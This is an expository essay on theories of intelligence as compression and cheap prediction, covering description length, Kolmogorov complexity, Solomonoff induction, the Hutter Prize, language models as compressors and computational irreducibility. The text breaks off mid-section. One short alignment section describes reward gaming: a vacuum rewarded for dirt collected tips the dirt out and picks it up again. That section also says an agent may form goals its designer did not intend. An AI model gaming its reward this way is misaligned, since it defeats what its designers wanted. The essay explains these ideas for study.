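# Intelligence as Compression and Cheap Simulation of the World, and What It Implies for AI Alignment

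## The idea, and the terms needed to follow it

Several accounts of intelligence in psychology, philosophy and computer science share the idea that an intelligent agent can work out what the world will do with less time or effort than it would take to wait and see or to experiment. For example, suppose someone throws a ball at 17.2 metres per second upwards and 10.5 metres per second forwards. Dividing twice the upward speed by the acceleration of gravity (9.81 metres per second squared) gives a flight time of about 3.5 seconds. Multiplying that by the forward speed gives a landing point a little under 37 metres away. Anyone who does these calculations quickly enough knows where the ball will land while it is still in the air.

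A cubic metre of air holds more than 10^25 molecules, and someone who tried to calculate every collision between them and the ball would still be working long after the ball had stopped. The short sum avoids this work by leaving out air resistance, which introduces some error. *Embodied Heuristics*, a paper on rules of thumb in perception and action, gives a fuller formula that includes the ball's mass and a term for friction. It also works without tracking molecules, but it still leaves out wind and spin.

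### Craik's small-scale model

Kenneth Craik, a Cambridge psychologist, gave the idea its classic statement in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), where he broke prediction into three steps. The thinker translates an outside process into symbols, reasons from those symbols to others, and translates the result back into outside events, for example by building a bridge to the finished design. The builder could also have learned what works by putting up bridges haphazardly and seeing which collapsed.

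Machines of Craik's day already worked like this. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers, looks nothing like the sea, but it traces the height of the tide by adding up oscillations of several frequencies. Craik called such a device a model because its parts are related to each other in the same way as the parts of the process it imitates, in the respects that matter at the time. He thought either of two similar things could serve as a model of the other, and that the choice was purely a matter of "cheapness, speed, and convenience". Shipbuilders tested the design of the liner *Queen Mary* on a small model in a tank because the model was cheaper and easier to test than a full-size ship.

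Craik then applied this idea to the mind. He hypothesized that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality and of its own possible actions in its head can test alternatives, pick the best and react to situations before they arise. He admitted that the anatomical evidence was scanty, and he expected every model to break down somewhere because a model differs from what it models.

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce came close to this idea in 1896. *What are mental models?*, an introduction to the psychology of reasoning, quotes his description of a reasoner who forms a diagram of the premises and experiments on it mentally. Peirce wanted to know how people see what follows from what. He did not compare the resources required, as Craik later did.

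The accounts that share Craik's idea have no single founding text. Some measure economy in bits, some in steps of computation, and some in experiments that nobody has to run. Intelligence also has other definitions. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Joseph Chen (2026) compares six (IQ scores, solving complex problems, maximising reward, adapting to an environment, learning efficiently and predicting well) and reports that none is widely agreed on. Chen favours prediction, but adds that the agent must also be able to benefit from what it predicts, as a fielder does by moving to where the ball will land.

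### Agents, environments and policies

An agent, in the standard definition from Russell and Norvig's textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents*, is anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. This covers a person, a robot taxi and, at a stretch, a pocket calculator. The environment is everything outside the agent. The environment's state is everything about its condition at a given moment that affects what happens next. An action is anything the agent can choose to do.

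In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which a program learns from numerical scores), Sutton and Barto divide the exchange between agent and environment into time steps. At step t the agent receives the state S(t) and chooses an action A(t). One step later it receives a number, the reward R(t+1), and the new state S(t+1). A function p(s′, r | s, a) gives the probability of each next state s′ and reward r after action a in state s. In this framework, that function completely describes how the environment behaves. Real agents rarely see the whole state, so Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, distinguishes the state from the observation, which is the agent's possibly partial view of it. The agent then chooses each action based on everything it has observed and done so far.

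A policy is the rule that turns what an agent has observed into an action. Sutton and Barto point out in their opening chapter, *Introduction*, that a policy may be a lookup table, which is a stored list of situations and responses, or may involve a long search. A program is the instructions that carry out the policy on some machine, and quite different programs can produce the same behaviour. Russell and Norvig give the example of a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. It sucks if its square is dirty and otherwise moves to the other square. A table listing the right action for every possible history of observations would grow without end, but the program takes only three lines because it ignores the history.

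Two very different programs can produce nearly the same behaviour in the fielder. One predicts the landing point and runs there. The other adjusts the fielder's running speed so that the tangent of the ball's angle above the horizon increases at a steady rate, which brings fielder and ball together without computing a landing point. This takes even less computation, and most theories of catching rely on a visual rule of this kind.

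Aguado and López-Moliner (2025), in *The predictive outfielder*, tested the two explanations in virtual reality. They had 12 people run for simulated balls that started 40 metres away, with gravity at its normal strength or 10 per cent stronger or weaker. The change in gravity should affect a runner who uses only visual angles differently from one whose prediction includes an expected value for gravity. The paths of the 11 people whose data they kept fitted the predictive model better, as if the runners combined Earth's usual gravity with the simulated gravity, using weights of about 0.19 and 0.81.

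The experiment needed altered gravity because the two explanations predict almost the same running under ordinary gravity. Even when an explanation fits behaviour well, behaviour alone is weak evidence about the program that produces it. *Computational elements of natural vision* describes a model that treats catching as control under uncertainty. The simulated fielder obeys all the proposed visual rules, although the model neither measures nor represents the angles in them.

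### Bits, steps and trials

An agent can save three things: bits of description, steps of computation, and trials in the real world. Description length is the number of bits needed to write something down, including the program that decodes it. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest such description. The amount of computation is the number of elementary steps a calculation takes. A trial in the real world is an actual attempt, such as building a bridge that may fall down.

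*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) bases its definition on description length alone. In Choi's terms, a system memorises if its description grows with the number of different answers it can give, and knows if its description stays fixed while the number of answers grows without limit. A times table is an example of memorising, since a table for single digits has 100 entries of about 7 bits each, and one up to 100 × 100 has 10,000 entries. Long multiplication counts as knowing because the method stays the same length however large the numbers are.

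Outside arithmetic, lookup tables quickly become too large to store. Russell and Norvig calculate that an agent that can receive P different observations at each moment and lives for T moments needs a table with P + P^2 + … + P^T rows. For chess that comes to at least 10^150 rows, while the observable universe has fewer than 10^80 atoms. But a short program can sometimes replace a table, and their example is the five-line program for Newton's method that replaced the thick printed tables of square roots engineers and schoolchildren once used. To find the square root of a, the program starts from a guess x and repeatedly replaces x with the average of x and a/x. For the square root of 2, it goes from 1 to 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.41422. The program stores almost nothing, but it has to do a little computation each time instead of looking up the answer.

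In that case the extra work is trivial, but it isn't always. Suppose an agent receives 100 yes-or-no observations and has to answer yes or no. A lookup table needs a row for each of the 2^100 possible combinations, about 1.27 × 10^30. If the question is whether the number of yeses is even, a one-line program can answer it in 100 steps, and the table has no advantage.

In a second example, the agent observes which of 100 packages are waiting on a dock and must say whether they can be split between two lorries with exactly equal loads. A short program with a list of the weights can try every way of dividing the packages. With all 100 packages there, it may have to try up to 2^99 divisions, which could take 20 trillion years at a billion a second. The finished table would give the answer at once.

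| Way of answering | Bits stored | Steps per answer | Real trials beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table, filled in by loading real lorries | about 10^30 | about 100 | 10^30 or more |
| Short program that tries every division | a few thousand | up to about 10^30 | 100 weighings |

There are better methods than trying every division, so the last row describes the most obvious short program, not the difficulty of the question itself. The program needs few bits and trials but a huge number of steps, while the lookup table needs many bits and trials but few steps. Someone could also fill in the lookup table by running the program once for every row, which would avoid loading lorries but require even more computation, all of it in advance.

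Choi's measure has no term for time, so if two programs have the same length and give the same answers, they count as equally intelligent even if one is quick and the other takes 20 trillion years. That is a serious gap for anyone who thinks intelligence means answering in time to act. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter limits both the length and the running time of the programs being compared.

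The same tension turns up in research on people. Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, model how people plan a path through a maze and how they predict where a ball will land after it drops through a set of bumpers. For the ball, their simulation starts with only the ball and the floor. It moves the ball a little, checks what the ball is about to hit, adds that object and moves on, and it gradually forgets objects that have stopped mattering. For the mazes they scored several ways of planning by the formula

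V = E[U] − α · C(computation) − β · C(representation),

where E[U] is the expected usefulness of the plan (shorter paths score higher), C(computation) is the number of positions the search examines, C(representation) is the number of objects it keeps in memory, and α and β set the price of each.

Over 40 random mazes, the just-in-time method scored best under most combinations of penalties for computation and memory. When computation was penalized heavily and memory lightly, a planner that included every object did better. When computation had no penalty and memory had a small one, the best planner was one that chose the ideal set of objects in advance. Chen and colleagues stress that to find out exactly which objects are safe to leave out, this last planner has to consider a simulation that includes all of them. Finding a simpler model can therefore take more computation than using the full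 one. People seem to avoid this problem. In two experiments, they had to uncover obstacles with a mouse while planning. The just-in-time model's predictions of which obstacles they uncovered correlated with the data at 0.88 and 0.95, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for the model that chooses the ideal set.

Trials are in some ways the hardest of the three resources to save by engineering, because faster computers don't shorten a real-world trial such as building a bridge. Zhu notes that learning from scratch by trial and error can be prohibitively expensive for robots, and that there is often no easy way to reset an attempt in the real world. This is why planning is appealing. It means predicting the results of several actions and comparing them before choosing one.

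### Where the goal sits, and whether anyone can read it

How efficiently an agent compresses and simulates the world doesn't determine what it is trying to do, which is the main concern of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want from them. Russell and Norvig compare two robot taxis, which may drive identically on the way to the airport. The first stores its destination separately from its knowledge of the roads and uses both to work out its turns, so a programmer can send it somewhere else by changing only the destination. The second has only rules for when to turn and when to go straight. Those rules lead to one place, so a programmer who wants a different destination has to replace them all.

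In reinforcement learning, the natural place to look for a goal is the reward. Sutton and Barto hypothesise that everything people mean by goals amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal, the reward. They treat the reward calculation as outside the agent, even when it happens inside the robot's body, because it defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will. So the reward function records what the designer asked for, which may not be what the designer wanted. If a vacuum cleaner is rewarded for the amount of dirt it picks up, the best policy is to clean the floor, tip the dirt out and pick it up again.

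Efficiency itself can also give an agent a goal, according to *Agency As a Natural Abstraction*, an essay on the theory of agents. The essay argues that a system in a complicated enough world needs many models of that world, and that the efficient approach is to learn one general procedure for building and using them. It argues that this procedure would include pursuing goals. The support for these steps is partly informal, and the resulting goal need not be the designer's.

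This idea raises two questions for alignment. The first is whether the goal of an agent that predicts with little computation is in the reward outside it, in a separate item like the taxi's destination, or spread through its rules of behaviour. The second is whether people can find and read the goal, if it is inside the agent, before the agent acts on it.

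## Compression as prediction

An agent that predicts the world with little effort has to store its knowledge in a compact form. Information theory makes this connection exact, in that any method that predicts a sequence well can also be used to compress it well, and vice versa. Some researchers go further and say that compressing well amounts to being intelligent, but this claim is much more disputed.

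### From probabilities to bits

If a model assigns an event probability p, the ideal code for that model uses log2(1/p) bits to record the event. An event with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and an event with probability 1/8 takes three. An event with probability 1 takes zero bits, because recording it adds no information.

Suppose a coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time, and 1,000 tosses give 900 heads and 100 tails. The length of the record depends on what the model expects:

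| Probability the model gives heads | Bits per head | Bits per tail | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no model) | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 70% | 0.515 | 1.737 | 637 |
| 90% | 0.152 | 3.322 | 469 |
| 99% | 0.0145 | 6.644 | 677 |

The overconfident 99 per cent model uses slightly fewer bits for each head, but the extra bits it uses for the tails more than cancel this reduction. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved in 1948 that the true probabilities set a lower limit on the average length of a code.

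A code that handles each toss separately saves nothing, because it can't send 0.152 of a bit and must use at least one whole bit per toss. Arithmetic coding, a method from the 1970s, avoids this by encoding the whole sequence as one number between 0 and 1. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and assigns the lower 90 per cent to heads and the upper 10 per cent to tails. It keeps the part that matches the first toss, splits that part in the same proportions, and repeats this for each later toss. After three heads the interval runs from 0 to 0.729, and a tail then narrows it to between 0.6561 and 0.729. Any number in that range identifies the sequence, so the encoder picks one with few binary digits. Here it picks 11/16, which is 0.1011 in binary, and sends 1011.

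A decoder that has the same model and is given the number of tosses, four, repeats the splitting and checks at each step which part contains 11/16. Four heads would have left a much wider interval, from 0 to 0.6561, and one digit would have been enough. The width of the final interval is the product of the probabilities the model gave to the tosses, so likely sequences get short codes. With exact arithmetic, the code for the whole message is at most two bits longer than the ideal length, however long the message is.

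Language models are trained to reduce the sum of log(1/p) over the words that actually come next in a text, where p is the probability the model gave each word. That sum is also the length of the text when compressed with arithmetic coding. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) point out in *Language Modeling Is Compression* that standard training therefore teaches language models to compress. A compressor can also be used to predict. If adding a letter to a file makes the compressed version three bits longer, the compressor in effect gives that letter a probability of 1/8.

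### Paying for the model

The 469 bits in the table assume that the decoder already knows how biased the coin is. A full description has to include that information. The minimum description length principle (MDL), which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, does this by adding the two costs together. In its simplest, two-part form, which Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, sets out, the best hypothesis H for some data D is the one that minimises

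L(H) + L(D | H),

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis and L(D | H) is the number needed to describe the data with its help. Stating the coin's bias to the nearest hundredth takes about 7 bits, so the total comes to 476. Stating it to six decimal places takes about 20 bits and saves next to nothing on the tosses.

Grünwald's main example is fitting a curve to points on a graph. A polynomial of degree n − 1 can pass through any n points, but it follows every random variation in the data and usually predicts new points badly. Under MDL, the description of the data must include all of that polynomial's coefficients. A simpler curve that misses the points slightly needs fewer bits overall, because it has fewer coefficients and the corrections to it are small.

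The sender can also transmit the data without sending a model. In a prequential code, sender and receiver start with the same predictions and use the same procedure to update them as the data arrive. For the coin, they could set the probability of heads before each toss to (heads so far + 1) / (tosses so far + 2), which starts at 50 per cent. The 1,000 tosses then take about 474 bits, 5 more than if both had known the bias from the start. These extra bits, known as the regret, are needed because sender and receiver have to learn the bias from the tosses.

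Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, applied this to neural networks that classify images. On two standard image sets, the regret had a correlation above 0.9 with the drop in performance from training images to new ones, so networks with shorter descriptions in this sense generally coped better with new images. This is encouraging for MDL, but it is a correlation on two similar sets. Yang and colleagues note that researchers still dispute whether Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, works for networks large enough to memorise all their training data.

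### The shortest program and the ideal predictor

In practice, MDL needs a restricted language for hypotheses, such as polynomials or coin biases, while Kolmogorov complexity allows any computer program as a hypothesis. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then stops.

Grünwald compares three strings of 10,000 bits. The first repeats 0001, and a one-line program can print it. The second comes from tossing a fair coin, and almost certainly no program much shorter than the string can print it. The third has about four times as many 0s as 1s in no particular order, so it can be compressed to roughly 7,200 bits. Strings like the second are by far the most common. There are far fewer short programs than strings, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than 10 bits.

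K(x) depends on the programming language, but switching languages changes it by at most the length of a compiler, whatever the string, because a program in one language will run in another if a compiler comes with it. This hardly matters for long strings. For a short string, the compiler may be longer than the data, so the choice of language can determine which hypothesis looks simplest.

The bigger problem is that K(x) is uncomputable, meaning that no program can work it out for every string. If one could, a short program could use it to search through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity is over a million bits. That program would itself be a description of the string, far shorter than a million bits, which is a contradiction. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, relate this to an old paradox about "the least natural number that cannot be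 described in less than twenty words", a phrase that describes the number in thirteen words.

Ordinary compressors such as gzip give an upper limit on K(x), but no general method can rule out a shorter description. For example, gzip can't compress the binary digits of π, although a short program can print any number of them.

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, uses the same idea for prediction. It runs every possible predictor at once and averages their answers, giving a predictor q that is l(q) bits long a weight of 2^(−l(q)). The probability of a string x is then

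S(x) = Σ 2^(−l(q)) · q(x),

where q(x) is the probability that predictor q gives to x. No term in the sum is negative, so S(x) is at least as large as any single term. Taking logarithms gives

log2(1/S(x)) ≤ log2(1/q(x)) + l(q).

If some 500-bit program predicts a sequence very well, Solomonoff induction needs at most 500 more bits than that program to encode the entire sequence, even if the sequence is a billion symbols long. It therefore cannot keep making large errors that the program avoids, and nobody has to know the program in advance. This makes it the theoretical ideal of prediction, although some alignment researchers argue that its weighting of programs is malign. It is uncomputable because it would have to consider every program, including those that never finish.

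Arithmetic coding, two-part MDL with a restricted set of hypotheses, and prequential coding are all computable, but Grünwald explains that any computable method will miss some regularities.

### The argument that compression is intelligence

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who developed Kolmogorov complexity independently of Kolmogorov and Solomonoff, said that "comprehension is compression". Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has argued that a network that compresses text well enough must learn the facts behind it. Queloz and Beckmann (2026) examine this tradition philosophically in *Why We Care About Understanding*.

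The argument begins with the premise that a system can predict better than chance only if it has found regularities in the data. This is true of new data, but a system that has seen the data before can remember them, as a lookup table does. Counting the model's own bits as part of the description removes the advantage of memorising, but the model can still exploit flukes. Queloz and Beckmann point out that a superficial correlation can shorten the description of past data without helping to predict future data.

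The next premise is that shorter codes require deeper regularities. The favourite example is from astronomy, where Tycho Brahe filled a catalogue with planetary positions, Kepler replaced most of it with three laws and a few numbers for each orbit, and Newton's laws covered moons and comets as well. Queloz and Beckmann object that a stenographer could also make Brahe's catalogue much shorter by copying it in shorthand. The shorthand copy can't be used to predict where Venus will be next month, because it only exploits regularities in the notation.

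Sutskever's example is a detective story, where predicting the culprit's name requires understanding the plot, but predicting it correctly saves very few bits. If there are ten equally likely suspects, knowing the culprit saves log2(10), or about 3.3 bits, when the detective gives the name. A novel of 500,000 characters takes about 400,000 bits at 0.8 bits per character, which is roughly what the best small compressors achieve on Wikipedia. A compressor can therefore improve a great deal without predicting the culprit, and understanding the plot becomes important for further improvement only after the easier savings have run out.

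Finally, the argument works only if finding these regularities is the same as understanding. The usual objection is that a program that makes zip files understands nothing about the documents it compresses. Queloz and Beckmann reply that even such a program has found something real, namely which strings repeat and which symbols are common. For them, the question is whether a given compression has captured the planets or only the way someone wrote about them. They define understanding as having a mental model, in Craik's sense, of how a domain fits together, and treat compression as something such a model makes possible.

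They also give an example in which the most compact system is harder to use. A single logical operator, the Sheffer stroke, can replace "and", "or", "not" and every other operator, and one axiom written with it is enough for all of propositional logic. But "A or B" becomes (A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B), and longer statements become almost unreadable. Using fewer operators makes every piece of reasoning longer, so the total L(H) + L(D | H) increases for ordinary use.

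Queloz and Beckmann seem right to distinguish compression from what makes it possible, but the argument then supports a weaker claim than Chaitin's slogan. Good compression is evidence that a system has found some structure, but the file size doesn't identify that structure. Understanding also differs from intelligence if, as Chen holds, an intelligent agent must be able to benefit from its predictions. A file compressor uses its predictions only to save space.

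### The Hutter Prize

Matt Mahoney proposed text compression as a test of intelligence in 1999, according to *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026), which also cites evidence that compression correlates with how well language models do on other tasks. Marcus Hutter set up the Hutter Prize on the same principle in 2006. Since 2020, entrants have had to losslessly compress enwik9, the first billion bytes of a 2006 copy of English Wikipedia. The prize's home page, *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, argues that Wikipedia is a good snapshot of human knowledge, so its ultimate compressor would have to "understand" all of that knowledge.

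The score is the size of the compressed file plus the size of the program that unpacks it. The program has to run in about 50 hours with less than 10 gigabytes of memory. Each improvement of 1 per cent earns €5,000. Vladimir Ivanov set the current record in July 2026 with a total of 100,424,672 bytes, about a tenth of the original. He beat David Freelan's entry from five days earlier by 7.5 per cent and won €37,300. The best total in 2019 was 116,673,681 bytes.

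The smaller file may not come from a better grasp of what Wikipedia says. The documentation for Freelan's entry, *cmix-obias*, lists 15 changes that made an earlier winner's program run 76 per cent faster. Freelan used the time saved to run a larger neural network inside the compressor, and added a small correction network of 23,002 bytes. Much of this skilful work consists of fitting more calculation into 50 hours. Fraser (2026), in *The Hutter Prize*, notes that entries often exploit Wikipedia's formatting and conventions, and that nobody knows whether the winners are learning syntax, meaning or just layout. Fraser also suspects that recent entries fit this one file too closely.

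*Towards a Better Hutter Prize* objects to the prize's rule that the size of the program counts toward the score. The rule prevents entrants from hiding the answers in the program, but it also shuts out large language models. If an extra terabyte of model saves 0.01 bits per byte of text, it improves the score only after about 800 terabytes of text. The essay proposes that entrants instead predict future edits to Wikipedia, which nobody can memorise because they don't exist yet. OpenAI's 2026 Parameter Golf contest used the same kind of measure, scoring language models by the bits they needed per byte of text. *Parameter Golf*, an account of the contest, reports that entrants cut the starting score of 1.2244 to 1.0565 in six weeks by improving only the algorithms.

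### A language model as a compressor

In 2023, Delétang and colleagues tested how well a large language model could compress data. They paired arithmetic coding with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model trained mostly on text. They gave it one gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, small greyscale patches of photographs and recorded speech. They split the data into separate pieces of 2,048 bytes and kept the model's parameters fixed, so the model had to pick up the patterns in each piece as it went along.

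Chinchilla compressed the photographs to 48.0 per cent of their original size and the speech to 21.0 per cent, according to the paper's results table (the abstract gives 43.4 and 16.4 per cent). On either set of figures, it beat PNG, a format designed for images, which compressed the photographs to 58.5 per cent, and FLAC, a format designed for sound, which compressed the speech to 30.3 per cent. Much smaller networks trained only on Wikipedia made the photographs and speech larger. What Chinchilla had learned from text was general enough to help it compress quite different data.

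Given the left half of each row of pixels in a picture, Chinchilla continued the row with less noise than gzip did. Neither result was coherent, though, so Chinchilla's compression did not amount to understanding photographs.

The comparison also looks very different by the two-part standard, which counts the model's own size. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes. Adding this to each compressed gigabyte raises the figures to 14,048 per cent of the original size for photographs and 14,021 per cent for speech. Chinchilla reduced the text to 8.3 per cent of its size, compared with 23.0 per cent for LZMA2, the method used by the program 7-Zip. At those rates, it would have to compress about 950 gigabytes of text before its savings over LZMA2 made up for its own size. It is therefore a terrible compressor for a single gigabyte, but could be a good one for the text of a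 large part of the internet.

### Solving puzzles by compressing them

CompressARC, a 2025 system, starts by contrast with almost nothing. It works on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, and the solver has to apply the rule to one more grid. *MADIL* (2025), a paper on another MDL system for these puzzles, shows why compression might help. Listing the colours of a 10 × 10 grid takes 100 × log2(10), or about 332 bits. A short rule that produces the second grid from the first saves most of those bits, so the shortest description of a puzzle should contain its rule.

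*MADIL* searches for the rule among programs. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) instead trains a new 76,000-parameter network for each puzzle, starting from random weights and using only that puzzle. The network turns a block of random numbers into all the puzzle's grids, including the missing answer. Training reduces the total number of bits needed to specify the input numbers and to correct the network's mistakes on the given grids. The missing grid adds no bits to this total, so the network fills it in using whatever pattern describes the others.

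In one puzzle, the colour of each box depends on which side of the grid it is on. After 50 training steps the network drew the dividing lines in the right places, and after 350 it gave the boxes the right colours. Liao and Gu found that the finished network's input held the positions of the dividing lines and a table matching colours to directions, which is much how a person would describe the rule. They call this a lucky run because in some repeats the network lost one of these pieces of information, and when it did, it usually failed.

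With about 20 minutes per puzzle and two guesses, CompressARC solved 20 per cent of the evaluation puzzles and 34.75 per cent of the training puzzles. A standard image network, also trained on one puzzle at a time, solved 0.75 per cent. The work came third among the papers in the 2025 ARC Prize. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisers' report, calls the network's ability to generalise remarkable for its small size.

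Compression may not fully explain the result. Liao and Gu designed the network's structure by hand, using the training puzzles as a guide. It treats rotated, mirrored and recoloured puzzles alike, and it has built-in operations such as shifting a picture by one pixel. The standard network lacked these advantages, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of compression from that of the design. The formula for description length also omits the network's 76,000 weights, which a complete two-part description would have to include.

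*The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey from March 2026, reports that greater resources account for most of the recent progress on ARC puzzles. The winner of the main 2025 contest used 266,000 artificial puzzles and 3.2 million altered examples to score 24.03 per cent on a harder set. The survey contrasts this "more with more" approach with the "more with less" of compression. The two are less opposed than this contrast suggests, because training a large network to predict its data also shortens the code for that data. The difference depends on whether the code length includes the bits needed to describe the model itself. Neither way of counting includes the time the model takes to produce an answer.

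## Cheap simulation: savings in computation

Judging descriptions only by their length can favour one that nobody could use. The shortest program that reproduces everything on Earth may be one that computes the motion of every particle from the basic laws of physics. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) considers this possibility and concludes that the program would probably need more computation than any physical observer could perform. Chess has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its rules fit in a few hundred bytes, and a short program could play perfectly by examining every possible continuation, but it would never finish. DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero takes far more bytes to describe, because its neural network has tens of millions of parameters, but it chooses moves quickly.

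An agent that has to predict in time to act must therefore save steps, which may require storing more bits. The computational saving is the difference, or the ratio, between the computation needed to run a process step by step and the computation needed to predict the result that matters. For a few very simple processes, we can count both exactly.

### A shortcut through Rule 90

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each holding 0 or 1, which all update together at every step. A cell's new value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of values, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each combination, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules, numbered 0 to 255.

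Under Rule 90, each new cell is the XOR of its two neighbours, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Let c(t, x) be the value of cell x after t steps, and let ⊕ stand for XOR. Then

c(1, x) = c(0, x − 1) ⊕ c(0, x + 1).

Applying the rule a second time gives

c(2, x) = c(0, x − 2) ⊕ c(0, x) ⊕ c(0, x) ⊕ c(0, x + 2).

Any value XORed with itself is 0, so the two middle terms cancel. Two steps of Rule 90 therefore have the same effect as one step with the neighbours twice as far away. By the same argument, four steps reach cells four places away, eight steps reach cells eight places away, and after ten doublings

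c(1024, x) = c(0, x − 1024) ⊕ c(0, x + 1024).

Direct simulation takes much longer. To get one cell after 1,024 steps, it computes 3 cells in the row before, 5 in the row before that, and so on back to 2,047 cells in the first new row. Including the final cell, the total is 1 + 3 + 5 + … + 2,047 = 1,024², or 1,048,576 cell updates. Under Rule 90, the result depends on only every other cell in each row of this triangle, so skipping the rest cuts the work roughly in half, but the shortcut needs only one XOR.

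Both methods take only a few lines of code, so they barely differ in description length, but one requires about a million times more computation than the other.

The shortcut also works for other numbers of steps, but less well. Simulating 1,000 steps takes six jumps, because 1,000 = 512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 8. Each jump doubles the number of starting cells involved, so the answer is the XOR of 64 starting cells. Simulating 1,023 steps takes ten jumps and involves 1,024 starting cells. This requires 1,023 XORs instead of 1,046,529 updates, so the saving drops from a factor of a million to a factor of a thousand.

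### Rule 30 and computational irreducibility

Rule 30 is almost as simple. Each new cell is the left neighbour XOR (the cell itself OR the right neighbour), where OR gives 1 if at least one value is 1. The OR prevents the cancellation that makes Rule 90 easy. Starting from a single black cell (a 1), Rule 30 produces a pattern with some regularity on its left side and a centre column that looks like a series of coin tosses.

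In 2019 the physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram offered $30,000 in prizes for answers to three questions about that column. Finding the nth cell by running the rule takes about n² cell updates (Wolfram, 2019, *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*). One question is whether every method of finding the nth cell takes effort that grows at least in proportion to n. Another is whether the column ever starts to repeat. It doesn't in the first billion steps, but according to the web page *Rule 30* (Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler), nobody can yet prove that it never will.

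Wolfram's name for a process that nobody can predict with much less work than the process itself does is computational irreducibility. He argues that it is common in nature as well as in simple programs. For Rule 30 it remains a conjecture, supported mainly by the fact that nobody has found a good shortcut. That is fairly weak evidence. Wolfram himself mentions that until the 1990s people assumed that computing the nth digit of π required all the earlier ones, and then in 1995 Simon Plouffe found a way to skip them. (Plouffe's method still takes an effort at least proportional to n.)

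Irreducibility also depends on the question. Even if there is no quick way to find the billionth cell, it is easy to predict roughly how many of the first billion cells are black. The actual number is 500,025,038, so a guess of half, which requires no simulation, is off by about 0.005 per cent.

### Three ways to count time

Computer scientists have added running time to Kolmogorov complexity in several ways. Leonid Levin's version, usually called Levin complexity, is

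Kt(x) = min over p of [ l(p) + log2 t(p) ],

where p is any program that prints x, l(p) is its length in bits and t(p) is the number of steps it takes. Each doubling of the running time costs one extra bit.

The logarithm comes from a search method that Levin also invented. Suppose someone wants a solution to a problem and has a checker that recognises a correct one. Universal search runs all programs side by side and gives a program of l bits a share 2^(−l) of the available time. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, state the resulting guarantee as

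T(search) ≤ 2^(l(A)) · T(A),

where A is any program that solves the problem and T(A) is the time it takes. A 20-bit program that needs 1,000 steps would turn up within about a billion steps. Taking the logarithm of the right-hand side gives l(A) + log2 T(A), the same sum as in Levin complexity. A low value therefore means that blind search would find the program fairly soon. For a 300-bit program, however, the factor is already about 10^90.

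Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior (2002) is a way of assigning probabilities for prediction. Like Solomonoff induction, it gives more weight to short programs, but it also favours fast ones, and unlike Solomonoff induction it is computable. Achille and Soatto describe a closely related scheme that divides a program's weight by its running time. These weights can still be impractical to compute. Achille and Soatto cite a result that the time needed to approximate them grows doubly exponentially with the precision required.

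Charles Bennett's logical depth (1988) is a number of steps. It is the time that a nearly shortest program takes to produce a given string. A deep string has a short description but takes a long time to unpack. The differences are easiest to see with three strings of a million bits:

| String | Kolmogorov complexity | Levin complexity | Logical depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0001 repeated | a few hundred bits | about 20 bits more | about a million steps |
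| Coin tosses | about a million bits | about 20 bits more | about a million steps |
| Centre column of Rule 30 | a few hundred bits | about 40 bits more | about a trillion steps, if there is no shortcut |

The coin tosses are complex but shallow, because their shortest program just contains the string and prints it. The Rule 30 column is simple, but it is deep if no shortcut exists for computing it. If its program is as long as the one for the repeated pattern, a weighting like the speed prior makes the column about a million times less probable than the pattern, because the column's program runs a million times longer.

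None of these measures is a good test of whether an agent can answer in time. The program that tries every way of dividing the packages could take trillions of years, but Levin complexity adds only 99 bits for its 2^99 steps. Logical depth counts the steps in full, but it is a property of the string and doesn't depend on how many steps an agent can run in time.

### What an observer with limited time can learn

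Finzi and colleagues instead fix a time limit in advance. They consider only programs that can, within T steps, calculate the probability of any possible data set and also generate samples with those probabilities. Among these they choose the program P* that minimises

|P| + E[log2(1/P(X))],

where |P| is the program's length in bits, X is the data and E is the average over the data that might turn up. This is two-part MDL with a time limit. The length of the best program, |P*|, is the epiplexity of the data, written S_T(X). The remaining term, E[log2(1/P*(X))], is the time-bounded entropy, written H_T(X). In the example of 1,000 tosses of a biased coin, the 7 bits that state the bias would count towards epiplexity, along with a small fixed program, and the 469 bits that record the tosses would count towards entropy.

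Epiplexity is meant to measure the structure an observer can find in the data with the time available, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random to that observer. Both can differ between observers of the same data.

The clearest example is a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a much longer string that no fast program can distinguish from coin tosses. If it turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits, the output contains only 256 bits of information in Shannon's theory, because the seed determines all of it. The output's Kolmogorov and Levin complexities are also low, since a short, fast program can print it from the seed.

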